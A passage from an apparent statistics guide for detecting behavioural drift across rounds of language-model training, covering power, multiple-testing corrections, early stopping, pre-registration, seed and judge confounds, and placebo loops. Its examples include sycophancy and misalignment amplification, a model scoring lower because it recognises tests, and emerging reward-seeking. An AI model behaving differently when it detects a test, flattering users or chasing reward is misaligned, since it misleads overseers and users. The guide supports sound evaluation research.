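Simulation is useful when the slopes are far from normally distributed or the researcher plans a different test. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) took results from five seeds per method, divided them by each method's average, resampled them, and multiplied one side by 1.5 to create a known effect. A rank test detected the effect in 33% of simulations with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. The real comparison was not significant with five seeds but was with fifteen. Resampling cannot produce a result more extreme than those in the pilot,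 so it may miss an occasional failed run.

### When rounds are expensive

If training uses far more of the budget than scoring, a researcher can run more loops with fewer rounds in each. Twelve rounds of training are enough for three runs of four rounds or six runs of two. In the invented loop, the shorter runs give less precise slopes (a standard deviation of 2.0), but having six of them raises the power from 37% to 51%. The claim then covers only the first two rounds, which is a serious limitation if the behaviour might level off or appear late.

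Pooling the standard deviation across related recipes can help even more. With 19 degrees of freedom, the threshold for three runs falls from 4.30 to 2.09 and the power rises from 37% to about 78%. The researcher should decide which recipes to pool before seeing the main experiment's results.

Large effects need fewer runs. If the true slope were 5 points per round instead of 2, three runs of the invented loop would detect it 93% of the time.

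### Designs to adapt

The table uses the invented loop's true slope of 2 points per round, random steps of 2 points, and evaluation noise of 2 points with 400 prompts. Every score, including each run's round 0 score, uses fresh prompts. The last column gives the slope that a two-sided 5% t-test would detect with 80% power.

| Design | Rounds trained | Answers scored | Standard deviation of one run's slope | Power | Detectable slope |
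|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 runs of 4 rounds, 400 prompts | 12 | 6,000 | 1.20 | 37% | 3.9 |
| 3 runs of 4 rounds, 1,600 prompts | 12 | 24,000 | 1.07 | 43% | 3.5 |
| 6 runs of 2 rounds, 400 prompts | 12 | 7,200 | 2.00 | 51% | 2.9 |
| 5 runs of 4 rounds, 400 prompts | 20 | 10,000 | 1.20 | 79% | 2.0 |
| 5 runs of 4 rounds, 1,000 prompts at rounds 0 and 4 only | 20 | 10,000 | 1.10 | 86% | 1.8 |
| 3 runs of 8 rounds, 400 prompts | 24 | 10,800 | 0.78 | 63% | 2.6 |
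| 6 runs of 4 rounds, 400 prompts | 24 | 12,000 | 1.20 | 90% | 1.7 |

To adapt a row, the researcher puts pilot values of σ and τ into the variance formula and takes the square root. For a given number of runs, the detectable slope is proportional to the result. If both standard deviations were 3 points instead of 2, the researcher could detect a slope of about 3.0 with five runs of four rounds. Showing that a loop causes no meaningful drift usually takes more runs than detecting a rise, as a later section explains.

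## Many behaviours, many settings and early stopping

The calculations so far assume one behaviour, one recipe and a number of rounds fixed in advance. But a researcher might track several behaviours, try two judges, vary the learning rate and keep training while the scores look interesting. Each of these choices makes it more likely that a trend will appear by chance.

### How the opportunities add up

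If a training loop changes no behaviour, each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. Across 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testing five behaviours with two judges at two learning rates already takes 20 tests. These tests aren't fully independent, because judges scoring the same answers tend to agree. This usually brings the true figure below 64%, but it can still be far above 5%.

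The choice of prompts and rounds matters too, even if the researcher runs only one formal test. Suppose the true level never changes and each score has an independent error of 2 points. A researcher who measures the rise from the lower of rounds 0 and 1 to the higher of rounds 3 and 4 will, on average, find a rise of about 2.3 points.

A correction for multiple tests has to count every test that could have led to a claim, including those the researcher ran but did not report. A claim that requires every test to pass, such as a rise according to both judges or an increase at every round, needs no correction.

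### Holm, Benjamini-Hochberg and the largest statistic

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, m. Holm's method gives the same protection and can find more:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, up to 0.05 for the largest.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Only the p-values before it are significant.

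This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, however the tests are correlated.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results:

1. Sort the p-values in the same way.
2. Compare the kth smallest with 0.05 × k/m.
3. Find the largest k that passes. That p-value and all smaller ones are significant, even if some of them missed their own thresholds.

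The guarantee holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positive correlation. The table applies both methods to invented p-values for five behaviours.

| Behaviour | p-value | Holm threshold | Significant (Holm) | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Significant (Benjamini-Hochberg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.003 | 0.010 | Yes | 0.010 | Yes |
| Overconfidence | 0.012 | 0.0125 | Yes | 0.020 | Yes |
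| Refusals | 0.020 | 0.0167 | No | 0.030 | Yes |
| Answer length | 0.038 | 0.025 | No | 0.040 | Yes |
| Hedging | 0.300 | 0.050 | No | 0.050 | No |

Only sycophancy would be significant under Bonferroni. Holm's method suits a handful of behaviours when each significant result will become a claim. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a screen of dozens of behaviours, when the researcher will follow up the significant ones and can tolerate a few false positives.

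*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction within each set of related tests in a comparison covering 31 languages. How researchers divide tests into sets can change which results are significant. If only one p-value is small, at 0.008, it is significant in a set of five tests but not in a set of 31, so researchers need to fix the sets in advance.

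Neither method takes advantage of the correlations between behaviours. If several measures of flattery all move together, a permutation test on the largest statistic is usually more powerful:

1. Compute a trend statistic for every behaviour, such as the Mann-Kendall S.
2. Shuffle the order of the rounds, moving all the behaviours' scores for a round together.
3. Recompute the statistics and record the largest.
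4. Repeat for every possible order, or for many random ones.
5. For each behaviour, the corrected p-value is the share of shuffles whose largest statistic is at least as large as that behaviour's original one.

Moving the scores together preserves their correlations. But shuffling rounds assumes that the rounds are exchangeable when there is no trend, and carry-over between rounds violates this assumption. A researcher with several independent runs can instead compute a slope for each behaviour in each run and reverse the signs of all of a run's slopes together. This is valid if the slopes are symmetric around zero when there is no trend.

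### Too few rounds for many behaviours

Correcting for multiple behaviours can make significance impossible in a short series. Five scores from one run in perfect order have a one-sided p-value of 1/120, which passes a Bonferroni correction for at most six behaviours, since 0.05/6 is 1/120. With seven behaviours, no trend can pass, even if all seven rise at every round. Holm's method has the same limit because its first threshold is the same as Bonferroni's. With two-sided tests, the limit is three behaviours.

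Under Benjamini-Hochberg, perfect orders can be significant if they make up at least a sixth of the behaviours, for example four out of 20. The permutation test's corrected p-value depends on how many different orders the behaviours show. Exactly one of the 120 shuffles puts a given behaviour's scores in perfect order, and behaviours with the same order share that shuffle. If 20 behaviours show only five different orders, the corrected p-value for a perfect rise is 5/120, or 0.042. Bonferroni would give 20/120, or 0.17.

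Carry-over makes the limit stricter. Under the random-walk null without evaluation noise, five scores are in increasing order with probability 1/16, which is not significant even for a single behaviour.

With more rounds, a steady trend can more easily remain significant after correction for many tests. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) follows 17 features of a model's writing over generations 0 to 10, all chosen before any trajectory was available. Under the exchangeable null, where all orders of the eleven scores are equally likely, a perfect rise has a probability of about 1 in 40 million, so it would remain significant after correction for 17 tests. Under the random-walk null, where each step is equally likely to go up or down, the probability is 1/1,024, or 0.017 after a Bonferroni correction. More runs also help, because p-values from a t-test on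 slopes have no fixed minimum.

### Twelve amplifications in 270 trials

A sweep runs one loop under many settings. In their document experiments, Roe and colleagues ran 12 sweeps over three traits and four models, with 270 trials in all. Twelve trials met their rule for amplification, which was a rise of at least 15 points in round 4 or later. Five of these were for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment.

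Whether 12 is more than chance depends on how often a loop without drift meets the rule. Suppose three rounds are eligible and every score has independent normal noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, a loop without drift would meet the rule 4.4% of the time, or about 12 times in 270. If the standard deviation is 4 points, that falls to about three times in 270. Roe and colleagues meant their threshold to exceed the noise, so there may be few false positives, but we can't tell from the count alone.

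The sweep is better evidence about how common amplification is. If the trials were independent, the 95% Wilson interval for its frequency would run from 2.6% to 7.6%, and any false positives among the 12 would lower the estimate. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that amplification is rare in settings like these. This conclusion does not extend to very different settings, because the frequency depends on which settings the researchers chose to include.

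The sweep is much weaker evidence about any single setting. For Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment amplified in some trials with 30 generated documents per round, but persisted or faded with 50. When Roe and colleagues varied the batch size and learning rate around such cases, the behaviour faded in most variants but amplified in several, which makes it less likely that all the original cases were measurement errors. Roe and colleagues also read the answers from one apparent case of bliss and found them largely inconclusive.

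### Why a large rise shrinks on repetition

A measured rise is the true rise plus an error, so the setting with the largest measured rise tends to have a large positive error. Suppose 20 settings of the invented loop all have a true net change of 2 points, and each measured change has a standard error of 4.9 points, as it does with random steps of 2 points. The largest of the 20 measured changes will average about 11 points, but a repeat of that setting will average 2.

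If the true changes differ between settings, part of the winner's advantage is real. When both the true changes and the errors are normal, the expected result of a repeat is

average + V_true / (V_true + V_error) × (measured rise − average),

where V_true is the variance of the true changes across settings and V_error is the variance of the errors. If the true changes have a standard deviation of 3 points, the fraction is 9/(9 + 24), or 0.27. A setting that rose by 13 points, when the average was 2, would be expected to rise by about 5 on repetition. This is one reason why only a quarter of the chat repeats by Roe and colleagues amplified again, even with the original seeded model.

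Selecting test questions has the same effect. *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) ran a loop in which the language model Qwen3-4B wrote small computer programs and trained on their true outputs. The exam was 889 programs whose output the starting model had failed to predict in four attempts. Averaged over four runs, the score rose by about 12 points in round 1. On a fresh exam of 2,340 programs not selected this way, the score rose only from 8.3% to 8.7%.

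Some questions had entered the first exam partly because the starting model did badly on them by chance, and that bad luck did not recur in later rounds. Schröder attributes the first-round gain largely to this selection. Rounds 2 and 3 produced more durable gains, adding 5.0 and 2.9 points on the fresh exam.

The remedy is to choose settings and prompts on one set of runs and estimate the trend on another, with fresh prompts.

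### Five values across successive model versions

Successive releases of commercial models raise similar problems. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) presented models with ten dilemmas, each a choice between two of five values: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. A model's profile gives the share of its consistent choices that favoured each value. The shares add up to 1, so if one rises, at least one other must fall. Autonomy and equity moved in opposite directions in all six model families, so separate tests of the two would partly count the same evidence twice.

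Mitic and colleagues tested all five values together on 22 versions. For each family f and value j, they computed ρ, the rank correlation between version order and the value's share. They then combined the families:

Sⱼ = Σ_f (k_f − 1) ρ_{f,j}, T = Σⱼ |Sⱼ|,

where k_f is the number of versions in the family. To get a p-value, they shuffled the version order within each family 200,000 times, moving whole profiles so that the dependence between values stayed intact. The result was p = 0.013. Using the largest |Sⱼ| instead of the sum gave 0.012. Autonomy, which fell, and equity, which rose, were also significant individually after a Bonferroni correction for five values.

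But when all six families had equal weight, the p-value was 0.18. Mitic and colleagues defend their weighting by pointing out that two families, DeepSeek and Grok, had only two versions each. A two-version series can only go up or down, so its correlation is always +1 or −1, however small the change. Equal weighting gives that correlation as much influence as the one calculated from GPT's six versions.

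Weighting each correlation by k − 1 is statistically justified because ρ has a variance of 1/(k − 1) if order doesn't matter, so noisier correlations get less weight. The two short families contribute 63% of the variance of each Sⱼ under equal weighting, but 13% under the chosen weights. Without those two families, the result is significant with either weighting (p = 0.0037 and 0.0068).

The gap between 0.013 and 0.18 shows that the evidence is fairly strong for the four families with at least four versions but does not establish a trend shared by all six developers. DeepSeek and Grok moved in opposite directions on autonomy. Leaving out only Grok gives p = 0.0019, but this is weak evidence because Grok was the one family in which autonomy rose.

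It is also easier to justify a weighting after seeing the alternatives, so a reader should want to know when the researchers chose it. New versions probably inherit data and methods from earlier ones, and this carry-over would make the p-values too small.

### Stopping when the trend appears

Suppose a researcher looks at the scores after round 3 and stops if all four are in perfect order. Otherwise, the loop runs for one more round, and the researcher accepts a trend if the five scores have at most one adjacent pair swapped. Each rule has a false-positive rate of 5/120, or 4.2%, under the exchangeable null. The combined rate comes from counting the 120 orderings of five scores:

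- In 5 orderings, the first four scores are in perfect order, because the fifth can then take any of five ranks.
- Another 5 orderings have at most one adjacent swap, but 2 of them are already in the first group: the perfect order and the one that swaps rounds 3 and 4.
- This leaves 5 + 3 = 8 orderings, so the false-positive rate is 8/120, or 6.7%.

If the researcher is also willing to train a fifth round and apply the ordinary 5% test to six scores, the false positive rate rises to 56/720, or 7.8%. Carry-over raises the rate for this two-look rule further, to 19.8% under the random-walk null without evaluation noise.

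The simplest protection is to set the number of rounds in advance and report them all. Stopping early for a reason unrelated to the scores, such as running out of computing time, does not raise the error rate.

Researchers who want to test before all the data are in can use alpha spending, which divides the 5% false-positive rate among the planned tests in advance. For example, testing at the 1% level on the first look and at 4% on the second keeps the total at or below 5%. This helps little with a rank test on one short run. With five scores, a 5% test can count at most 6 of the 120 possible orderings as significant, and stopping whenever the first four scores are in perfect order uses up 5 of them. Alpha spending is more useful when a researcher adds whole runs in batches and tests the slopes after each batch.

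A spending plan gives no protection unless the loop enforces it. Schröder's loop recorded significance levels of 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042 for deciding whether each round's model should replace the previous one. These levels equal 0.05 divided by 1×2, 2×3 and 3×4, a series whose total never exceeds 0.05 however many rounds follow. But the loop did not enforce them and advanced every model that scored higher on its development questions. As a result, three of the 12 accepted steps did not meet their significance levels.

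Always-valid methods let a researcher look after every observation. An always-valid 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at every look, not just at one chosen in advance, and is therefore wider than an ordinary interval. The corresponding tests work like a series of fair bets. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the sycophancy rate is still 20%, and the researcher wants to detect a rise to 28%:

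1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. Multiply it by 0.28/0.20 = 1.4 after each sycophantic answer and by 0.72/0.80 = 0.9 after each honest one.
3. Reject the null hypothesis if the stake ever reaches 20.

If the rate is still 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, however long the test continues. If the true rate is 28%, the stake takes about 170 answers on average to reach 20.

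*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) develops a sequential test with an adjustable tolerance for small changes. The test detected changes in toxicity and translation performance using hundreds of prompts. Such tests let researchers check one model's answers repeatedly, but a claim about a training recipe would require each new observation to come from a new training run.

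### What to register before the first round

A pre-registration is a dated plan that the researcher commits to before seeing the results. For a training loop, it should specify:

- the claim, its direction and the smallest change that matters;
- the behaviours, prompts, judge and baseline round;
- the numbers of rounds and runs, which parts of each run get new seeds, and any rule for stopping early;
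- the trend statistic, the null hypothesis, and the set of tests that the correction covers;
- the treatment of failed runs and incoherent models;
- the conclusion that each possible result would support, including a null result.

The plan for Schröder's November 2026 experiment called for four runs of three rounds each. A round counted as an improvement if the exam questions that only the new model answered correctly significantly outnumbered those that only the previous model did, at the 5% level. A run succeeded if all three rounds improved, and the experiment succeeded if at least three runs did. All four runs succeeded.

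The plan prevented Schröder from changing the criterion afterwards, but the criterion itself had weaknesses. The exam favoured a large first-round gain, and the design drew on three earlier experiments with the same exam. The test also treated the 889 questions as independent, although they came from only 25 templates. When the error bars allowed for this, the two-sided interval for the third-round gain excluded zero in only one run. The test compared individual models, and the evidence about the procedure that produced them is weaker. As Schröder notes, four successes in four runs give a sign-test p-value of 0.0625.

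Specifying the conclusions in advance matters most when a result is promising but falls short. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did so in a later reinforcement-learning experiment, which had one training run per condition and was not a multi-round loop. One aim was to train their Greek model to obey instructions to reason in English. They would call this behaviour "trainable" only if compliance rose by at least 15 percentage points and reached 60%, without much loss of obedience to the opposite instruction. A rise of less than 5 points would count as a null result. Compliance rose from 44.8% to 53.9%, so they reported that the behaviour responded to the reward but did not meet the criteria for "trainable".

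Researchers should also report departures from the plan. *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists the outcome of each main experiment under the rule written for it, including one result that matched neither predicted pattern. It also discloses that one computing job started before its tests were committed.

A planned analysis can fail because the software doesn't record the data it needs. *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (Schröder, 2026) registered tests that compared models task by task, but the software recorded which attempts had passed, not which task each belonged to. As a result, nobody could compute the planned tests for the later rounds. Running the full analysis on a small pilot or on simulated scores before training would have exposed the missing labels.

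## Ruling out other causes of a trend

Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that long free-form answers made fine-tuned models appear to have forgotten an ability they still had. All 12 of the fine-tuned models they compared did worse on Greek commonsense questions than before fine-tuning, by about 3 percentage points. If gains and losses had been equally likely and independent, the probability of 12 losses would have been 1 in 4,096. But when the researchers asked the same questions in a constrained answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points.

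More runs would not have exposed this mistake, because the answer format affected every run in the same way. Repeating runs helps rule out chance as the explanation for a trend, but ruling out a cause shared by all the runs requires a control for that specific cause.

### A sampling seed that returns every round

Reusing the same random seed in every round of a training loop can produce a large trend. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) had small language models continue 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs. They kept 2,100 of the continuations, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them, and repeated the process for three rounds. When they sampled with seed 42 in every round, the share of four-word phrases that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in StableLM-2-1.6B. When they changed the seed each round, the share stayed above 0.95. Someone who saw only the first series would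 probably conclude that training a model on its own text quickly destroys its diversity.

The explanation lies in how vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, chooses each token (a word or part of a word). It divides the probability of every token in the vocabulary by that token's own random number, drawn from an exponential distribution, and picks the token with the largest result. This method selects each token with the right probability. But if a whole batch of prompts shares one seed, every prompt gets the same random numbers at the same step. A token that gets a very small number at step 5 will appear at step 5 in many unrelated answers.

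If a token has probability p and its random number is x, it wins with probability

w = exp(−x(1 − p)/p).

The average of w over all values of x equals p, so each answer by itself is a good sample. Only comparing answers reveals the problem.

Reusing the seed in the next round creates feedback. Fine-tuning makes the winning tokens more probable, and the same random numbers then favour them again. In Liu and Han's simplified model, training closes a fraction η of the gap between p and w, so the next round's probability is about

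p + η(w − p).

If a token starts with a probability of 20%, and x = 0.1 and η = 0.5, its probability over successive rounds is 20%, 44%, 66% and 80%. It would stay at 20% on average if x were redrawn each round.

Liu and Han separated the two factors by comparing four seed rules. The table shows the share of unique phrases at the start and after three rounds.

| Seed rule | Same random numbers for all prompts | Same random numbers every round | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
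|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | Yes | Yes | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| Fresh each round | Yes | No | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
| Fixed for each prompt | No | Yes | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| Independent | No | No | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

Diversity collapsed only when all the prompts shared a seed and reused it every round. Under that setup, diversity fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 in seven models from five families, while with independent seeds it stayed at or above 0.98 in all seven. Most conditions ran only once, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference across seven models.

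Repeating the loop does not reveal the cause of a trend, because each new run replays its own seed. When Liu and Han repeated the replayed loop with seed 43 in three models, diversity collapsed again. A t-test on the slopes of such runs would correctly show that the procedure produces a trend, but the researcher could still attribute it to the wrong part of the procedure.

The shared seed also distorted the score. When Liu and Han sampled from the round-3 model with a separate seed for each prompt, the share of unique phrases was 0.82 instead of 0.15. One phrase still opened 46% of the answers, so the model was damaged, but the shared seed made the damage look much worse. Sycophancy benchmarks that use one seed for all prompts have a related problem, because their answers are not independent and the usual standard errors assume they are.

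The remedy is to give each request its own seed, calculated from the run's seed, the round and the request number so that the experiment stays reproducible. Using a new shared seed each round only partly fixes the problem. Liu and Han extended three loops to eight rounds under that rule, and in two of them a single phrase spread to 15% and 30% of the answers. A quick check is to measure the share of answers to different prompts that begin with the same three words. In five untrained models, that share was 6% to 9% with a shared seed and at most 0.3% with separate seeds.

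Liu and Han found the same coding pattern in a peer-reviewed study of model collapse by Kazdan and colleagues. The study's script sends 64 identical prompts at a time under one seed, and in one round of its released data, three quarters of the texts appear between 54 and 60 times each. It is unknown how much this affected the study's conclusions.

### When the measuring instrument changes

A loop can take weeks, and the judge may change while it runs. Suppose a model gives sycophantic answers at a constant rate, and the judge flags 20% of all its answers. Between the scoring of rounds 2 and 3, the judge's provider releases an update that flags 26%. The scores are then 20, 20, 20, 26 and 26, with a slope of 1.8 points per round. All runs scored on the same schedule show the same jump, so their slopes agree closely and the trend looks very reliable.

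To prevent this, the researcher can save every answer and score all the rounds at the end, in random order, with one fixed version of the judge. If scores are needed along the way, rescoring the round-0 answers each time will show whether the judge has changed. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models against nine different reward models (models that score answers during training). As a similar precaution, they also scored every run with the original reward model, which none of the runs optimised.

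A change in the format of the answers can distort scores even when the judge stays the same. In one of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's comparisons, a software bug put a stray marker in front of a fine-tuned model's answers, which led the judge to fail otherwise correct ones. After they fixed the bug and judged the answers again, an apparent loss became a gain.

Longer answers can also raise a score. If every sentence has a 2% chance of containing flattery, a judge looking for any flattery will find it in 18% of ten-sentence answers and 33% of twenty-sentence ones. Training often changes answer length unintentionally. Answers grew longer under all three upgraded reward models that Wang and colleagues tested. In one setting of *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), summing the reward over an answer's tokens produced answers of about 30 characters, while averaging it kept them near 79.

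A researcher should therefore report answer length in every round and compare answers of similar length. Kirouane and Petrocheilos went further and rejected any behavioural measure that correlated with length, which ruled out every measure of repetition they tried. This rule is sensible for a claim about how the model reasons, but too strict for a claim about what users experience. Users read the whole answer, so longer answers expose them to more flattery even if the rate per sentence is constant.

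Some measures fail when the text stops making sense. In Liu and Han's experiments, Granite-3.3-2B degenerated into unrelated words and then strings of brackets and punctuation, even with independent seeds. Almost every four-word phrase was still unique, so the diversity score stayed near 1. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to another language model, did reflect the change. A judge can also mistake nonsense for a trait. In experiments by Roe and colleagues, repeated emojis scored nearly the maximum for superstitious optimism.

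A separate coherence score and a random sample of answers from every round will usually show whether a trend comes from answers becoming incoherent. If researchers exclude incoherent answers, they should report the share excluded next to each score, because the remaining answers may come from unusually easy prompts.

A score may also fall because the model is getting better at recognising tests. Suppose the model gives sycophantic answers 28% of the time in ordinary use but only 5% of the time when it recognises a test. If the share of test prompts it recognises grows from zero to 40%, the score falls from 28% to 18.8% with no change in ordinary behaviour. One control is to score two sets of prompts in every round, one taken from real conversations and one from the benchmark. If the gap between the two scores widens, recognition is a plausible cause, although the sets may also differ in other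 ways.

### Floors and ceilings

A percentage cannot keep rising at the same rate, so a constant training effect can look as if it is speeding up or fading. For example, each round might multiply the odds of a sycophantic answer, p/(1−p), by 1.5.

| Starting rate | After one round | After four rounds | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.0% | 9.4% | 7.4 points |
| 50% | 60.0% | 83.5% | 33.5 points |
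| 90% | 93.1% | 97.9% | 7.9 points |

All three series rise by 0.41 per round in log-odds, so this scale is useful for comparing loops that start from different levels. It also fits the formula from the introduction, in which a small push changes the rate by p(1−p) times a constant, because that change is a constant step in log-odds.

Some training methods do not produce constant steps even on this scale. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) analyses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. In each batch, a behaviour gains log-weight in proportion to π × Ā, where π is the share of answers that show it and Ā is their average advantage (how far their rewards lie above the average for their prompts). A rare behaviour therefore grows slowly at first, so its score can stay flat for several rounds and then climb even though the reward never changed.

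Log-odds also magnify noise when rates are near 0% or 100%. With 400 answers, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.10 at a rate of 50% but about 0.36 at 2%, and the log-odds of a score of exactly zero are undefined. Judge errors also create an artificial floor in the measured rate. With the error rates used earlier for GPT-5.4, a true fall from 2% to 0.2% would appear as a fall from 4.9% to 3.4%.

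It is better to choose prompts on which the starting model scores well away from both limits, then measure its baseline on fresh answers, so that prompts selected for chance scores don't produce an apparent change in round 1. The researcher should also choose the scale before seeing the results, because a trend can be steady on one scale but not on another. In the middle row of the table, the rise slows from 10 points in the first round to about 6 in the last, but the log-odds rise by the same amount each round.

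### Placebo loops

A placebo loop is the same loop with the supposed cause removed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used one in their reinforcement-learning experiment, which rewarded the Greek model for behaviour that a program could check. The share of answers without the requested final line fell from 24% to 2.5%, and the share in which the answer leaked into the reasoning fell from 3.5% to zero. In the placebo loop, which gave random rewards, both measures stayed flat. Extra training alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drops, although each condition had only one run.

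Training with random rewards can raise a model's score. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems. The model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards and by 21.4 points with random ones. Without the random-reward run, readers would have credited the correct rewards with the whole rise instead of the 7.7-point difference. Random rewards often failed to produce similar gains in other model families.

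Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the Qwen model's existing habit of writing code while reasoning. Random rewards made this habit more common because the training algorithm limits how far an answer's probability can change, and the limit happens to favour answers that were already likely. Wu and colleagues gave another explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). Qwen models could often complete MATH-500 questions from their opening words, so they had probably seen the benchmark before. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought steady improvement.

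The right placebo depends on the suspected cause. If a loop fine-tunes on answers that a judge selected, the placebo can use the same number of randomly selected answers. For preference training, the placebo can shuffle which answer in each pair counts as chosen. To test changes to a reward model, Wang and colleagues used a placebo copy retrained to reproduce the original's scores. They trained the altered reward models on the same pairs and changed only the labels.

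A placebo also needs rewards with a similar spread. In one algorithm Wang and colleagues used, a larger spread works like a higher learning rate, and the spread differed by a factor of up to 1.56 between their reward models. They repeated the experiment with equal starting spreads to check that the difference did not explain their results.

Comparing the training loop with a placebo loop adds noise because both vary between runs. In the invented loop, five runs give 79% power to detect a slope of 2 points per round. If the placebo loop has no drift and the same variation between runs, comparing five runs of each gives only about 64% power, and reaching about 82% takes seven runs of each.

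### Traits that accompany rewarded answers

Even if a trait rises with the real reward and stays flat with a random one, the reward need not favour the trait itself. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study traits that spread because they tend to occur in highly rewarded answers. They show that any change in the average level of a trait, T, obeys the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

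ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

Here s is the trait score of an answer, and ω is the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The first term, selection, is positive if answers with high trait scores became more likely. The second term, transmission, measures changes in the score of the same answer.

Suppose 20% of answers are sycophantic, and an update multiplies the probability of each sycophantic answer by 1.08 and that of every other answer by 0.98. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (1.08 − 0.98) = 0.016, so the rate rises to 21.6%. If a fixed judge scores the text, Δs is zero and selection accounts for the whole change. In the earlier example of the updated judge, the model never changed, so ω was 1 for every answer and the entire 6-point jump was transmission.

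Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. In all but one condition, each prompt included another person's suggested answer, which was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, so following a suggestion earned the reward only when the suggestion was right. To measure sycophancy, the researchers gave the model 512 questions with two different wrong suggestions each, and checked how much more often it chose a wrong answer when the prompt suggested it.

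The results varied between seeds. The model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in one of three runs at 50% accuracy, two of three at 75% and two of three at 90%. In the other conditions the final effect was near zero, and the model trained without suggestions answered 99% of the questions correctly. The effect therefore appeared in five of nine runs in the three high-accuracy conditions and none of nine in the rest. If the condition made no difference, all five would fall in the first group about 1.5% of the time, although the grouping was chosen after the results were known and the conditions shared training problems. This is fairly good evidence that correlation with reward can spread sycophancy, but it can't be used to predict the outcome of a single run.

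Summed over all of training and averaged over seeds, the Price estimate differed from the measured change by less than 0.016 in every condition. This agreement is partly expected, because calculating ω requires the models from both before and after each update. The equation also holds for accidental changes, so a good fit can't show whether the training recipe pushed the behaviour in one direction or the behaviour followed a random walk. The equation is useful for showing which answers became more likely.

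To test whether a trait is rising because it correlates with reward, a researcher can remove the correlation, for example by balancing the training data so that sycophantic and honest answers receive the same average reward. If sycophancy then stops rising, the correlation probably caused the rise.

### Forecasting each round's change

Turning this accounting into a forecast means replacing ω with something known before training. In a small update, ω rises roughly in line with the reward, so the expected change in a trait is

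ΔT ≈ κ Cov(s, r),

where r is the reward and κ depends on how strongly the model is trained. This has the same form as the formula by Shapira and colleagues in the introduction.

Wang and colleagues tested a version of this forecast in which r is the difference between an altered reward model and the original. They altered how much weight reward models gave to headings, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources. Before any of the 54 training runs from six starting models, they sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts and fixed their predictions. In 20 cases, the predicted direction was the same for all six starting models, and all 20 changes went in that direction. The forecast also explained 82% of the size of the changes in headings, lists and length, but that figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers fitted κ to the same runs. With κ frozen, the forecast explained 66%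 of the changes under three new reward models.

Wang and colleagues also predicted how far each model's reward would exceed the quality found by stronger judges, but this forecast did not stay accurate. The predicted ranking of the reward models had a correlation of 0.94 with the observed ranking over steps 20 to 30, but −0.77 by steps 160 to 200. In a training loop, it would be safer to make a new forecast from the current model before each round.

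Forecasts of how each round will change the score add evidence that a count of rises lacks. Under the random-walk null and without evaluation noise, four rises in four rounds have a probability of 1/16. If the researcher also ranked the rounds in advance by expected size of rise, and the ranking is unrelated to the accidental changes, the chance that all four ranks are right is 1/24, and the chance of both results is 1/384. Correctly predicting a fall is more convincing still. If the researcher reverses the reward for one round and the score drops as forecast, a gradually changing judge is an unlikely explanation for the series.

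A claim about the training recipe needs a forecast based on the selection rule or on an average over many batches, because a single batch can be unrepresentative by chance. Suppose a model is sycophantic 20% of the time, but by luck 23% of the answers in the next training batch are sycophantic. A forecast based on that batch will predict a rise and may well be correct. This would show that the change came through the training data, but the rise would still be due to chance in that run.

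Researchers are developing broader theories of this kind. *Beam Model Technical Report* found that, under reinforcement learning, a behaviour's starting frequency and its advantage under the reward together gave better predictions than starting frequency alone. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A reward-seeking model reasons about how to earn reward, though a model can earn just as much without doing so.

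If reward-seeking rises in a loop that adds new kinds of task as it goes, the growing variety of tasks may be responsible rather than the number of rounds. Running the same number of rounds with a fixed mix of tasks would separate the two effects.

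## Claiming that behaviour did not drift

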